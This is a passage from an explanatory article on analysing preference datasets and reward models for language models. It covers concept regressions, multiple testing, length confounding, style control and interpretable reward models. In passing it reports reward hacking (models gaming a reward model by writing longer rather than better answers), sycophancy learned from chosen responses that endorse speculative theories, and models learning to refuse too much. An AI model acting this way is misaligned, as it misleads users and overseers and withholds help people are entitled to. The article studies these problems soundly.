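$$\Pr(y_i = 1) = \sigma\Big(\alpha + \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij} + \gamma x_i\Big)$$

Each β_j now describes a change in one concept with the others held fixed. Suppose annotators like direct answers, with a joint coefficient of 0.8, and are indifferent to emojis. If direct answers tend to have more emojis, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two standardised features, a regression on emojis alone would give emojis a coefficient of roughly 0.4, while the joint regression would give them a coefficient near zero.

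Movva and colleagues found that responses on Chatbot Arena that avoid sexual roleplay or descriptions have a win rate 14 points lower. Voters there dislike refusals, and a response that refuses to write erotica also avoids sexual content, so refusals alone might have explained the result. But the effect persisted when they added the refusal feature to the regression, and it didn't change when they removed every pair in which either response explicitly refused, which was 8.8% of the data. The second check is stronger because the refusal feature measures refusals imperfectly, and a regression can control only for what the feature measures.

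Joint coefficients are not always better. Besides the refusal feature, the Chatbot Arena list has one for cautious, noncommittal framing (−21 points) and one for generic one-sentence refusals (−8). A joint regression with all three would estimate the effect of refusing with caution and generic wording held constant. Few real pairs differ in that way, so the estimate would be imprecise and of little practical interest. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each coefficient is about 2.3 times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. Researchers who want to know what a reward model might learn from the data can reasonably start with the one-concept estimates, since the model can use any feature that accompanies winning. Those who want to know which of several related concepts annotators respond to need the joint regression, although some concepts are too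 highly correlated to separate.

The set of concepts and the significance threshold can also change the result. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Movva and colleagues found that only 7 of 16 named features predicted choices when tested one at a time, but the ten strongest were all significant in a joint regression. The paper does not specify the joint test's threshold, which may have been less strict.

### How many of the associations are real

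Movva and colleagues test 160 named features across the seven datasets. If none were related to preference, testing each at p < 0.05 would still produce about eight false findings. They therefore apply a Bonferroni correction within each dataset, which lowers the threshold to 0.0023 for Chatbot Arena's 22 features, for example. Of the 160 features, 98 pass. With this correction, 160 unrelated features would produce only about 0.35 false findings across all seven datasets, so chance alone can't explain many of the 98.

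Passing the test is a poor guide to the size of an effect, because the result also depends on the amount of data. On Community Alignment, the largest dataset, 29 of 31 features pass, including at least one that changes the win rate by two points or less. On Chatbot Arena, only 7 of 22 pass, and at least three features with changes of five points or more fail. These counts therefore don't show that Community Alignment's annotators have four times as many preferences as Chatbot Arena's.

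A confidence interval is more informative. To compute a bootstrap interval, one draws a new dataset of the same size from the original pairs, with replacement, refits the regression, and records the change in win rate. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval. Movva and colleagues compute bootstrap intervals for their comparisons between datasets. The method works only if one resamples independent units, but pairs from the same prompt overlap. If a Community Alignment annotator's choice among four responses produced three fully redundant pairs, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.7. It is safer to resample whole prompts or whole annotators. Movva and colleagues resample annotators when they test predictions for individual people.

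Even with good intervals, the strongest associations in a list tend to be overestimates, because a feature can reach the top partly by luck. Choosing the features on one part of the data and estimating their effects on another avoids this bias. This matters most for methods that use the labels to find concepts, such as Inverse Constitutional AI or selecting SAE features with Lasso. An SAE trained without labels can't overfit to them, so selection occurs only when someone looks at the coefficients and decides which to report.

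### Large effects that explain little

A concept can have a large effect on the pairs where it occurs but account for few choices overall. On PRISM, responses that answer only "yes" have a win rate 32 points lower, but the feature is active in only 3% of pairs. Someone who used this feature where it was active and guessed elsewhere would pick the preferred response in 66% of those pairs, but in only about 50.5% of all pairs. Giving an informative answer of several sentences raises the win rate by 44 points, and this feature is active in 23% of pairs. Using it the same way would pick the preferred response in about 55% of all pairs.

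This is why ranking concepts by β can order them differently from ranking by change in win rate. A rare feature's standard deviation is small compared with its values on the pairs where it is active, so its standardised coefficient is small as well. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request (−31 points, 16% of pairs) looks far more important by change in win rate than Markdown formatting such as headings and lists (+19 points, 45% of pairs). If each feature had the same absolute value wherever it was active, both would have a standardised coefficient of about 0.26 in magnitude. Change in win rate better describes what happens when two responses differ on a concept, while the standardised coefficient better describes how much the concept contributes across the whole dataset.

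Movva and colleagues measure how much all the features explain together by predicting choices from them and comparing the AUC with those of two less interpretable models. These are a logistic regression on the full embedding differences and a reward model, fine-tuned from Meta's small open model Llama-3.2-3B, that they use to estimate the best achievable prediction.

| Dataset | SAE features | Embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
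|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The last column divides the features' gain over guessing by the reward model's. On average the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain and 84% of the embeddings' gain. (Both percentages are averages of the five datasets' ratios. Dividing the average gains would give 65% instead of 67%.)

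About two thirds of the average gap between the features and the reward model remains when the full embeddings are used, and the SAE accounts for the other third. HH-RLHF has by far the largest gap. Judging by how much prompt interactions helped its embeddings, many of its annotators' reasons depend on what the user asked, so more features of the same kind would not close the gap.

The figure of 0.672 probably overstates what the named concepts explain, since the prediction appears to use all 32 features, including those whose descriptions failed the fidelity test. The reward model's 0.766 may not be the highest achievable. An 8-billion-parameter version was barely more accurate on Community Alignment (68.7% against 68.6%), but both versions came from the same family of models.

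The match with annotators' own explanations (60.4%, against 33.3% for inactive features) is a useful second check, because a feature can predict choices without being a reason for them. Every feature matched some explanations, from 32 to 866 of the 5,000. However, the matching instructions told the language model to ignore direction, so if an annotator wrote that they loved the discussion of AI, the feature "does not discuss AI" counted as a match. The result therefore supports the claim that the features describe things annotators pay attention to, but it doesn't test whether the signs of the coefficients are right. Repeating the comparison with direction included would be easy and would test the regression much more directly.

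### Associations that hold only for some prompts

Sustainability has one of the strongest coefficients on Community Alignment, and responses that emphasise it have a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and concluded that the topic was mostly irrelevant to the request. For example, someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and one response recommended renting or thrift shopping. But one annotator chose a response describing a restaurant in Barcelona and praised it for mentioning local and sustainable ingredients. The coefficient averages over prompts where sustainability is relevant and prompts where it is not.

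If the researcher already suspects which prompts are exceptions, the regression needs only one more term that depends on the feature. For example, let q be 1 for prompts about food and 0 otherwise. Adding q and δ·q·z to the formula makes the coefficient β + δ for food prompts and β for the rest. If the researcher doesn't know which prompts to suspect, they have to search over kinds of prompt as well as concepts.

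*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for this search and applies it to Dolci, an open preference dataset. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example responses, then trained SAEs on its layer 24 activations. For each preference pair, the pipeline records every feature's highest activation on the prompt, on the chosen response and on the rejected response. A feature's shift is its value on the chosen response minus its value on the rejected one. Large SAEs often split one behaviour among several narrow features, so the pipeline also groups features into clusters. Features that tend to be active on the same prompts form prompt clusters, and features whose shifts rise and fall together form response clusters.

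It then tests every combination. Let u_im be the shift of pair i along response cluster m, and S(k) the set of pairs whose prompts most strongly express prompt cluster k. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in S(k)}[u_{im}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin S(k)}[u_{im}]$$

Δ is the average shift for prompts of a given kind minus the average shift for all other prompts. A positive Δ for refusal features on unsafe requests may mean the model would learn a sensible safeguard from the data, while a positive Δ on ordinary requests for advice may mean the model would learn to refuse too much. A test over the whole dataset could show that refusals are favoured in both cases, but it would not distinguish them.

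Subtracting the average for other prompts removes shifts shared across the dataset. Chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, and longer responses activate more features, so most shifts could be positive for reasons unrelated to the prompt. The subtraction doesn't remove a length difference specific to one kind of prompt, so a cluster in which the chosen responses are unusually long could still show shifts in many features.

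The subtraction also makes Δ easy to misread. A positive Δ means that a concept's average shift is higher in the cluster than elsewhere, but the shift can still be negative. Suppose that refusal features have an average shift of −0.3 across most prompts and −0.1 for medical questions. Δ for medical questions is then +0.2, even though the chosen responses to those questions contain less refusal than the rejected ones. Anyone using the ranking therefore also needs the average shift inside the cluster.

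Bhalla and colleagues also run the search from the responses. They group pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, regardless of which response won, and then test whether a concept appears more often in the chosen response within a group than outside it. If they had grouped pairs by their shifts instead, pairs where the winner was more religious, for example, would have ended up together, and finding that religious content wins in that group would have been circular.

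For each group and concept, Bhalla and colleagues compute a Welch statistic, which is the difference between the two averages divided by its standard error. It does not assume that the two sets of pairs have equal variance. They also split the data in half and keep only combinations where Δ has the same sign in both halves. This filter is weak on its own, since a combination with no real effect would pass half the time. With 100 groups and 100 response clusters, there would be 10,000 combinations to test, and a few hundred would look significant at the usual threshold by chance. Bhalla and colleagues call the results hypotheses, which seems right until someone has read the pairs.

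To check the predictions, they trained the model on Dolci's pairs and compared its responses before and after training. The predicted shifts accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual shifts when the search started from responses, and 58% when it started from prompts. The prompt-based predictions may have been worse because prompt clusters often covered only about 0.1% of the data.

Some of the clusters would have been very hard to find with one coefficient per concept. In one, the prompts propose speculative theories in physics and the chosen responses tend to go along with them. Bhalla and colleagues found little clearly sycophantic data in Dolci outside this cluster, so the effect of sycophancy would probably have been too small to notice in a regression over the whole dataset.

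### Reward models built from features

One can also train a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features and read the weights directly, instead of fitting a regression to finished features. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes one such model, SARM. Its developers first trained an SAE on activations from the layer halfway through a Llama-3 model. They used about 50 million sequences of web text and took only the activation at the last token of each, hoping to get features for the meaning of a passage rather than single words. The SAE has 16 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, which for the 8-billion-parameter Llama makes 65,536 features, of which 192 are active at once.

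They then discarded all the layers after the SAE and added one weight per feature, so that the score of a response is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

They trained this model on about 80,000 preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Writing z^c for the features of the chosen response and z^r for those of the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i\,(z_i^{c} - z_i^{r})\Big)$$

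This is the loss of a joint logistic regression on feature differences, with no intercept or length term, so w_i plays the role β_j did before. Here, though, training also adjusts the layers below the SAE, but not the SAE itself, so it can lower the loss by changing what activates a feature as well as the feature's weight. GPT-4o described the features after this training, so its descriptions at least refer to the finished model.

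The weights have plausible signs in the published examples. A feature described as harmful actions and advice has a weight of −0.000877, and one for calculations and programming has +0.000801. The weights are hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations are. If the harmful-advice feature were 500 units higher in one response than in the other, that response's odds of winning would be multiplied by 0.64, whereas a difference of 5 units would multiply them by 0.996. Comparing the weights of two features also requires knowing the size of their activations. The contribution w_i(z_i^c − z_i^r), averaged in absolute value over many pairs, would be a better measure of how much each feature matters.

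The descriptions need the same caution as those for embedding features. The feature named "ethical considerations", with a weight of +0.000706, also activates on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Part of its weight may reflect a preference for polite endings.

Using interpretable features didn't make SARM less accurate. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests preference judgements on topics such as factuality, mathematics and safety, the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 73.6. In the same 2025 comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 72.3 and Skywork-Llama-8B, a conventional reward model of similar origin, scored 71.8. SARM didn't lead on every topic; on factuality it scored 68.5 and GPT-4.1 scored 82.9. Replacing the SAE with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered SARM's overall score to 68.4, which is good evidence that the pretrained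 features helped, though not that their descriptions are accurate.

*SparseRM* describes a cheaper method that leaves the language model unchanged. For each SAE feature, its developers calculate how often it is active on preferred responses and subtract how often it is active on rejected ones. They select the 128 features with the largest positive differences and the 128 with the largest negative ones. A response's activation is then projected onto these 256 directions, and a small neural network turns the projections into a score s. It is trained with a margin loss:

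$$\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (s_w - s_l)\big)$$

Here s_w and s_l are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and γ is a chosen margin (not the length coefficient from earlier). The loss is zero when the preferred response scores at least γ higher than the rejected one, so pairs that already meet this margin don't affect training. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss doesn't give the score difference a probabilistic interpretation. The network combines the 256 projections nonlinearly, so no feature has a single weight. SparseRM can instead be interpreted through its list of selected features and their differences in frequency.

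SparseRM's accuracy is impressive given how little it trains, but an ablation with Gemma-2-9B-it shows that the choice of features contributes only a small part of that accuracy.

| Input to the scoring network | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Whole activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

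Random directions came within 1.4 to 2.9 points of the selected ones. Information about safety and truthfulness seems to be spread so widely through the activations that almost any few hundred projections recover most of it. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model depends on the concepts its developers have listed. Supporting such a claim requires a comparison with random directions. SARM's developers ran a version of this ablation by randomising the SAE, and got a clearer result.

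Even a well-estimated weight in a reward model does not measure what a population prefers. It is estimated jointly with tens of thousands of others, many of them for overlapping features, so two training runs could divide the same effect differently between related features and make nearly identical predictions. A positive weight on one feature may also mainly offset a negative weight on another. SARM's weights summarise 80,000 pairs assembled to train reward models, and the prompts and annotators were not chosen to represent a wider public. To estimate how many people in a country prefer direct answers, a researcher would need choices from a representative sample of them, on prompts like the ones they actually write, and a regression with few enough concepts to give each a stable coefficient.

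## Controlling for response length

Differences in length can make a concept look preferred when annotators do not care about it. Suppose annotators choose the longer response 65% of the time, whatever its format. Suppose also that when only one response in a pair contains lists, it is the longer one 80% of the time. The response with lists then wins 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 35% = 59% of these comparisons, although lists have no effect on annotators' choices.

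The apparent effect of lists disappears when the pairs are split by which response is longer. The longer response wins 65% of the time, whether it is the one with lists or the plain one.

More generally, if the longer response wins a share w of comparisons, and the response with the concept is longer in a share q of pairs, a concept with no effect will have a win rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

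The illusion therefore occurs only when there is both a preference for length and a concept that correlates with length. If either share is one half, the concept's win rate is 50%, as it should be.

Length can also hide a real preference. Suppose annotators choose the direct answer 60% of the time when both responses are equally long, but the direct answer is shorter in 80% of pairs. If longer responses have the same advantage as before, and the two effects add on the log-odds scale, direct answers win only about 50% of comparisons. A researcher who didn't control for length would conclude that annotators have no preference for directness.

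### Adding length to the regression

The simplest control is a length term in the regression, such as the difference in word count that Movva and colleagues use. They treat this term as optional and write that "length-like" features appear among the expressed preferences without it, but the appendix they cite for this is about random seeds and embedding models.

A linear term assumes that every extra word changes the log-odds by the same amount, so growing a lead from 10 words to 60 matters as much as growing it from 500 to 550. Suppose instead that, as before, the longer response wins 65% of the time whatever the margin. Half the pairs contain no lists and differ by 200 words. In the other half, one response has lists, the lengths differ by only 20 words, and the response with lists is usually longer. The 200-word pairs largely determine the slope, so the regression predicts that a response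 with a 20-word lead wins only about 52% of the time. The coefficient for lists absorbs the rest of the advantage, so the control removes almost none of the confounding and the regression gives lists a win rate of about 58% at equal length.

A nonlinear length term can help. It could be the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths, which treats 100 words against 50 the same as 1,000 against 500, or a spline, which is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces and fitted to the data. Any such term should change sign when the two responses are swapped. This rules out the squared difference in length, which is the same whichever response is longer.

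Sorting pairs into categories by length difference also allows for a nonlinear effect, but coarse categories leave some confounding. Suppose a slightly longer response wins 60% of the time and a much longer one wins 75%. If responses with lists are much longer in half of the pairs where they are longer, and slightly longer in the rest, they win 67.5% of those pairs. If plain responses are only ever slightly longer, they win 60% of the pairs where they are longer. Lists would again appear to help, even after splitting the pairs by which response is longer.

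The Reddit feature for long explanations and anecdotes is associated with winning even when the regression includes the word-count difference. Readers there may like detail or anecdotes for their own sake, or a straight line may fit the effect of length poorly. Adding a log-ratio term for length would be an easy way to check.

None of these functions lets the effect of length vary between prompts. A long answer is more useful when someone asks for a travel itinerary than when they ask whether a hot dog is a sandwich, and a single coefficient averages over both kinds of prompt. With enough pairs of each kind, a researcher can estimate a separate length effect for each.

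### Balancing the pairs instead

A researcher can avoid choosing a function of length by balancing the pairs. If only one response has lists in each of 1,000 pairs, and that response is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200, the researcher can keep all 200 pairs where it is shorter and a random 200 where it is longer. The response with lists is then longer in half of the remaining 400 pairs. To control for the size of the length difference as well, the researcher can balance the pairs separately within each range of differences, such as 1 to 25 words and 26 to 50. A stricter version keeps only pairs in which the two responses are nearly equal in length.

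Restricting the analysis to pairs of answers with similar lengths assumes only that pairs within that range are comparable, but it leaves less data. With 400 pairs instead of 1,000, the standard error of the win rate rises from 1.6 percentage points to 2.5. The remaining pairs may also be unusual. For example, two answers to a request for an itinerary are probably more likely to have similar lengths if both are short and generic, so the result may not apply to long, careful answers.

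For some concepts, few response pairs can be balanced by length. PRISM's feature for answering only "yes" is one example. Almost every alternative to a one-word answer is longer, so few real pairs show how such an answer does against another of the same length. The regression still produces an estimate by extrapolating from pairs with other length differences. Balancing would make the problem obvious, because the balanced subset would be nearly empty.

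### Removing length from the features

It is also possible to remove length from the features before relating them to choices. For a feature z and a length difference x, one fits a straight line that predicts z from x and keeps what is left over:

$$\tilde{z}_i = z_i - (a + b\,x_i)$$

If length x stays in the logistic regression, replacing z with z̃, the residual from a linear regression of z on x, changes the intercept and the coefficient for length but not β. If x is left out, β usually moves towards zero, because the model no longer accounts for some of the variation in choices. Residualising features that have already been learned therefore offers little advantage over including length as an ordinary control.

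Applying the same subtraction to the embedding differences before training the SAE has a larger effect, because it changes which features the SAE learns. Fewer of the 32 features would represent length, leaving more for other contrasts. However, concepts that correlate with length, such as detail, would also lose part of their representation. The feature names also become harder to interpret, because a feature for emojis would measure whether a response has more emojis than its length would predict. A long response with three emojis could then score lower than a short one with two.

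Removing directions can damage a model's performance. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used LEACE, which removes chosen linear information from a model's representations, on a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Removing the directions for eight sets of sentiment words lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. This is an extreme case, since sentiment words are closely tied to what the classifier is meant to detect. But usefulness and length may also be closely tied in preference data, so removing length could remove information about usefulness.

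### Predicting the result at equal length

Leaderboards of language models face the same problem, and some of them solve it by estimating the effect of length and then predicting what would happen without any difference. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, has a model judge compare a model's responses with those of a fixed baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fitted this regression for a model m and the baseline b:

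$$\Pr(m \succ b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{x}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\kappa_p\Big)$$

The term θ_m − θ_b represents the difference in the models' general quality. In the length term, x is the difference in length and s is its standard deviation. Because tanh is nearly linear for small differences and flattens for large ones, 2,000 extra words do not count ten times as much as 200. The last term, in which κ_p depends on the prompt, allows for prompts on which one model does better than its average.

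The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with x set to zero. If the two models are equally good, m's responses are longer by one standard deviation, and φ_m is 0.8, then, leaving aside the prompt term, m wins about 65% of comparisons but has a length-controlled win rate of 50%. Setting the difference to zero gives a cleaner comparison than averaging over the actual differences, as Movva and colleagues do. But it depends more on extrapolation, since a model that always writes twice as much as the baseline has no equal-length pairs from which to measure its performance.

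Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking the baseline model to be more concise or more verbose. Its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. AlpacaEval's baseline is a version of GPT-4 Turbo from 2023, so its rankings are now mainly of historical interest, but the method works with any baseline.

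LMArena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, uses a related method called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced it in *Does Style Matter?* (2024). They added four style terms to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes, for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k s_k\Big), \qquad s_k = \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

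Here f_k is the length or the count, and the model uses standardised values of s_k. Dividing by the total makes the difference relative, so 200 words against 100 gives the same value as 2,000 against 1,000. The leaderboard ranks models by θ, which corresponds to comparing responses in the same style.

In the 2024 analysis, the coefficient for length was 0.249, about eight times the coefficient for lists. GPT-4o mini and Grok 2 mini fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. LMArena first offered style control as an optional view and made it the default in 2025.

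Movva and colleagues found a 19-point advantage for Markdown on Chatbot Arena, but unlike style control, their regressions do not include a score for each model. If stronger models also use more Markdown, some of that advantage may reflect better answers rather than formatting. Adding the identity of the two models to the regression would test this.

### When a concept makes a response longer

All these controls treat length as something separate from the concept. That is reasonable if the two merely tend to occur together, for example because some models write long answers and also like lists:

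$$\text{lists} \leftarrow \text{writer's habits} \rightarrow \text{length} \rightarrow \text{choice}$$

The arrows point from causes to effects. Lists and choices are associated here only because both depend on the writer's habits. Holding length fixed blocks that connection and leaves any direct effect that lists themselves have on choices.

Useful detail is different, because adding it makes a response longer:

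$$\text{detail} \rightarrow \text{length} \rightarrow \text{choice}, \qquad \text{detail} \rightarrow \text{choice}$$

Adding detail can make a response longer, so some of detail's effect on preference passes through length. Controlling for length removes that part of the effect. Statisticians call this over-control. Suppose adding a worked example raises the log-odds of winning by 0.4 directly, and the extra words raise them by another 0.4. The response with the example would win 69% of the time against an otherwise identical response, but the length-controlled estimate would be 60%.

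Both figures are correct. The 69% is the result of adding an example and letting the response get longer, while the 60% comes from comparing that response with another of the same length that uses the extra words for something else. A developer deciding whether a model should give more examples probably needs the 69% figure, unless responses have a word limit. The 60% figure is more useful for judging whether annotators value examples for more than the added length.

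Even the smaller figure may be wrong if something else also lengthens responses. Suppose annotators like responses that mention exceptions. Among responses of the same length, those with more examples will tend to mention fewer exceptions, since there is less room for them. The regression will then underestimate the direct effect of examples, even if examples and exceptions are unrelated across the whole dataset. Including exceptions in the regression would solve this, but only if somebody has measured them.

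Both diagrams are often partly correct. Lists lengthen a response by adding line breaks and introductory phrases, and verbose models also tend to use more lists. Preference pairs alone can't show how much of the association between lists and length comes from each source. Counterfactual rewrites, which add or remove a list and leave the rest of the response unchanged, can provide better evidence.

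### Whether a taste for length is a bias

One reason to call the preference for longer responses a bias is that, in AlpacaEval, the same model gained or lost a large share of its wins depending on how verbose it was told to be, although its abilities had not changed. Training can also exploit this preference. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues showed that models trained against a reward model can raise their scores by writing longer responses instead of better ones. Annotators who read a response once, for pay, may also mind the extra length less than someone who reads such responses all day.

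But longer responses often contain more information. A person who asks for an itinerary may reasonably prefer one with opening hours and prices. Even in the AlpacaEval test, the model asked to be verbose could have added useful material, so its higher win rate was not necessarily a mistake by the judge. If developers treat every effect of length as bias, they may train a model to leave out details people want.

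Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which suggests that AlpacaEval's judge favoured length more than people did. But Arena voters also liked longer responses, since LMArena's length coefficient is positive. Length control removed the judge's entire preference for length, including whatever part it shared with those voters. The rankings still moved closer to the voters', so the judge's excess preference presumably distorted them more than removing the shared part did.

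The word-count coefficient combines a preference for padding with a preference for informative answers that happen to be long. Only the first seems clearly a bias, since repeating a point gives the reader nothing new. A researcher could separate the two by lengthening the same responses in two ways, by restating what they already say and by adding relevant information. Until someone has done that for a given dataset, it is safer to say that annotators favour longer responses than to call them biased.

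### What remains after adjusting for length

Length can still matter in a dataset that has been deliberately balanced. Ravuru and Srivastava looked for superficial patterns in RewardBench 2 by having GPT-4o read examples without their labels and propose patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for whether a response has more than 300 words. They then tested whether each pattern was associated with chosen or rejected responses, and kept those that were significant both in one part of the data and in a held-out 30%.

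The Ties subset contains questions with several acceptable answers, such as naming a Harry Potter house. Ravuru and Srivastava describe its construction as length-neutral in one place and label-neutral in another, but they still found two patterns related to length. The odds of rejection were 2.00 times as high when a response was much longer than its prompt, and 1.94 times as high when the word counts of prompt and response differed by more than three.

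Their interpretation that these patterns recover the known correlation between length and reward is too strong. The patterns compare a response's length with that of its prompt, not the competing response, and their direction is the opposite, since longer responses lose. The test also involved no reward model, so it cannot show that any model relies on length. It does show that length can still predict labels in a subset described as neutral, and that length relative to the prompt may matter. Prompt length cancels out of the difference in word count between two responses to the same prompt, but it does not cancel when the comparison uses a threshold such as "much longer than the prompt".

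*UNMASK* provides better evidence elsewhere that models learn to rely on length. In MNLI, a dataset for judging how one sentence relates to another, the second sentence is more often unrelated to the first when it is over one and a half times as long. Ravuru and Srivastava had GPT-4o rewrite such examples to remove the difference in length while preserving the correct label. The probability that two classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, gave to the "unrelated" label then fell by about 11 percentage points on average. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that shortening a sentence inevitably changes other things too, so length may not account for the whole drop.

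Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Testing of Conditional Mean Independence*, tested whether embeddings still help to predict judgements once length is known. With Y for the judgement, Z for length and other recorded properties, and X for the embedding, the hypothesis they try to reject is

$$\mathbb{E}(Y \mid X, Z) = \mathbb{E}(Y \mid Z)$$

It states that the average judgement, for given recorded properties, is the same whatever the embedding. To test it, they first predict Y from Z on half the data, using smooth curves instead of straight lines. On the other half they calculate each residual r, the actual judgement minus the predicted one. They then connect each response to those with the most similar embeddings and multiply the residuals of connected responses:

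$$T = \frac{-\sum_{(i,j)} r_i r_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{(i,j)} r_i^2 r_j^2}}$$

Suppose two similar responses have quality ratings of 0.8 and 0.7, while length predicts ratings of 0.5 and 0.6. The residuals are 0.3 and 0.1, so their product is positive. If length and the other properties explained everything except noise, positive and negative products would cancel on average, and T would approximately follow a standard normal distribution. If similar responses tend to both do better than predicted, or both do worse, T becomes strongly negative. To use all the data, Liu and colleagues swap the two halves and combine the results. They also repeat the test with 200 random splits and report twice the median p-value.

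They applied it to three kinds of judgement:

| Judgements | Number | Adjusted for | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human quality ratings in OpenAssistant | 3,400 replies | Prompt and response length, number of ratings | 0.0020 |
| Human error labels on mathematical solutions in PRM800K | 1,000 solutions | Length, number of steps, subject, difficulty, collection round | 0.0681 |
| Preferences of a Mistral-7B judge on Chatbot Arena | 3,000 pairs | Prompt and response length, models that wrote the responses | 0.0008 |

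Length does not fully explain the quality ratings or the Mistral judge's preferences. The evidence is weaker for the mathematical solutions, which had the smallest sample. An older test, which learns a function of the embedding instead of comparing neighbours as the graph-based test does, found nothing significant in any of the three cases. In simulations, the graph-based test usually detected nonlinear effects far more often than its competitors, so it is plausible that the two tests would disagree here.

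The natural explanation is that content matters, as Liu and colleagues conclude, but the embeddings could also contain properties the adjustment left out, such as formatting. They could also reflect length itself if the curves missed an interaction, such as judges preferring long answers only after long prompts. The test does not identify any concept or measure how large the remaining effect is. It can also miss an effect whose direction depends on length, since neighbouring responses of different lengths could then have residuals with opposite signs. It is best used before a search for concepts, to check whether there is anything to find beyond length.

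### How much the problem varies

The association with length varies in direction and strength even within RewardBench 2. The table gives one length-related pattern for each subset where Ravuru and Srivastava list any. The percentages are calculated from their odds ratios and the rejection rate among responses with each pattern.

| Subset | Pattern | Rejected with the pattern | Rejected without it |
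|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | 82% | 42% |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | 84% | 72% |
| Safety | At least eight line breaks | 82% | 69% |
| Math | None among 4 significant patterns | – | – |
| Factuality | None among 3 significant patterns | – | – |
| Precise_IF | None of 95 candidates was significant | – | – |

In Focus, responses over 350 words were rejected 82% of the time, the same rate as those over 300. Extra length beyond 300 words therefore seems to have made little difference, which a linear term would not capture. In all three subsets with a length-related pattern in the table, longer or more spread-out responses tended to lose, whereas on Chatbot Arena they tended to win. Applying a correction estimated on Arena votes to Focus would therefore increase the effect of length.

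In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models for HH-RLHF four extra inputs: response length, toxicity, whether the response was a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. The best model's AUC reached 0.84, while no model had reached 0.74 from the text alone. They report that the features had weak effects individually but influenced preferences in combination. The gain comes from all four inputs, so it doesn't measure the importance of length. Giving a reward model the length also doesn't control for it, because the model can then use length more easily. Even if the length input were the same for both responses, the model could still infer their lengths from the full text.

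How responses were generated probably matters as well. Community Alignment uses a single model, so its response lengths probably vary less than PRISM's, leaving less room for confounding. The variation in length is easy to check before collecting any labels.

### What to report

Readers can judge the role of length only if researchers report each concept's estimate with and without the length control. In their main results, Movva and colleagues report only the controlled change in win rate. Refusals are usually short and Arena voters tend to like longer responses, so the uncontrolled figure for refusals is probably lower than the reported −31 points, but readers can't tell by how much.

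The estimates should come with the distribution of response lengths. The most useful figures are the share of pairs in which the longer response won, the share in which the response with the concept was longer, and the typical length difference in each direction. If the response with the concept is longer in 98% of pairs, the controlled estimate depends heavily on extrapolation, even if its confidence interval is narrow.

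A balanced subset then provides a check that doesn't depend on the shape of the length term. For the two invented concepts from the start of this section, the results would look like this:

| Concept | Response with the concept is longer | Change in win rate, no control | Change in win rate, balanced subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains lists | 80% of pairs | +18 points | 0 points |
| Answers directly | 20% of pairs | +1 point | +18 points |

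If the balanced subset and the regression give different results, the regression's length term may have the wrong shape, or the pairs in the subset may differ from the rest. Refitting the regression on the subset alone helps to distinguish these explanations. If the new estimate matches the balanced result, either the pairs differ or the original length term fitted poorly over the full range, and adding a spline for length to the full regression will show which. If the estimate hardly changes, the length term is probably wrong even within the subset.

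## Comparing annotators, datasets and model judges

A concept that helps a response win in one dataset can make it lose in another. Movva and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each dataset, so the SAE features alone can't show these differences. Reddit's feature for slang and PRISM's feature for a formal tone, for example, come from different networks and have no common scale. To compare five of the datasets, they chose twelve descriptions general enough to apply to all of them. They then had GPT-5 mini compare the responses directly on each description, instead of using SAE activations.

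They refitted the regression for each dataset, controlling for the difference in word count. The control variable has to be the same in every dataset, but each dataset needs its own coefficient because the association with length varies so much between them.

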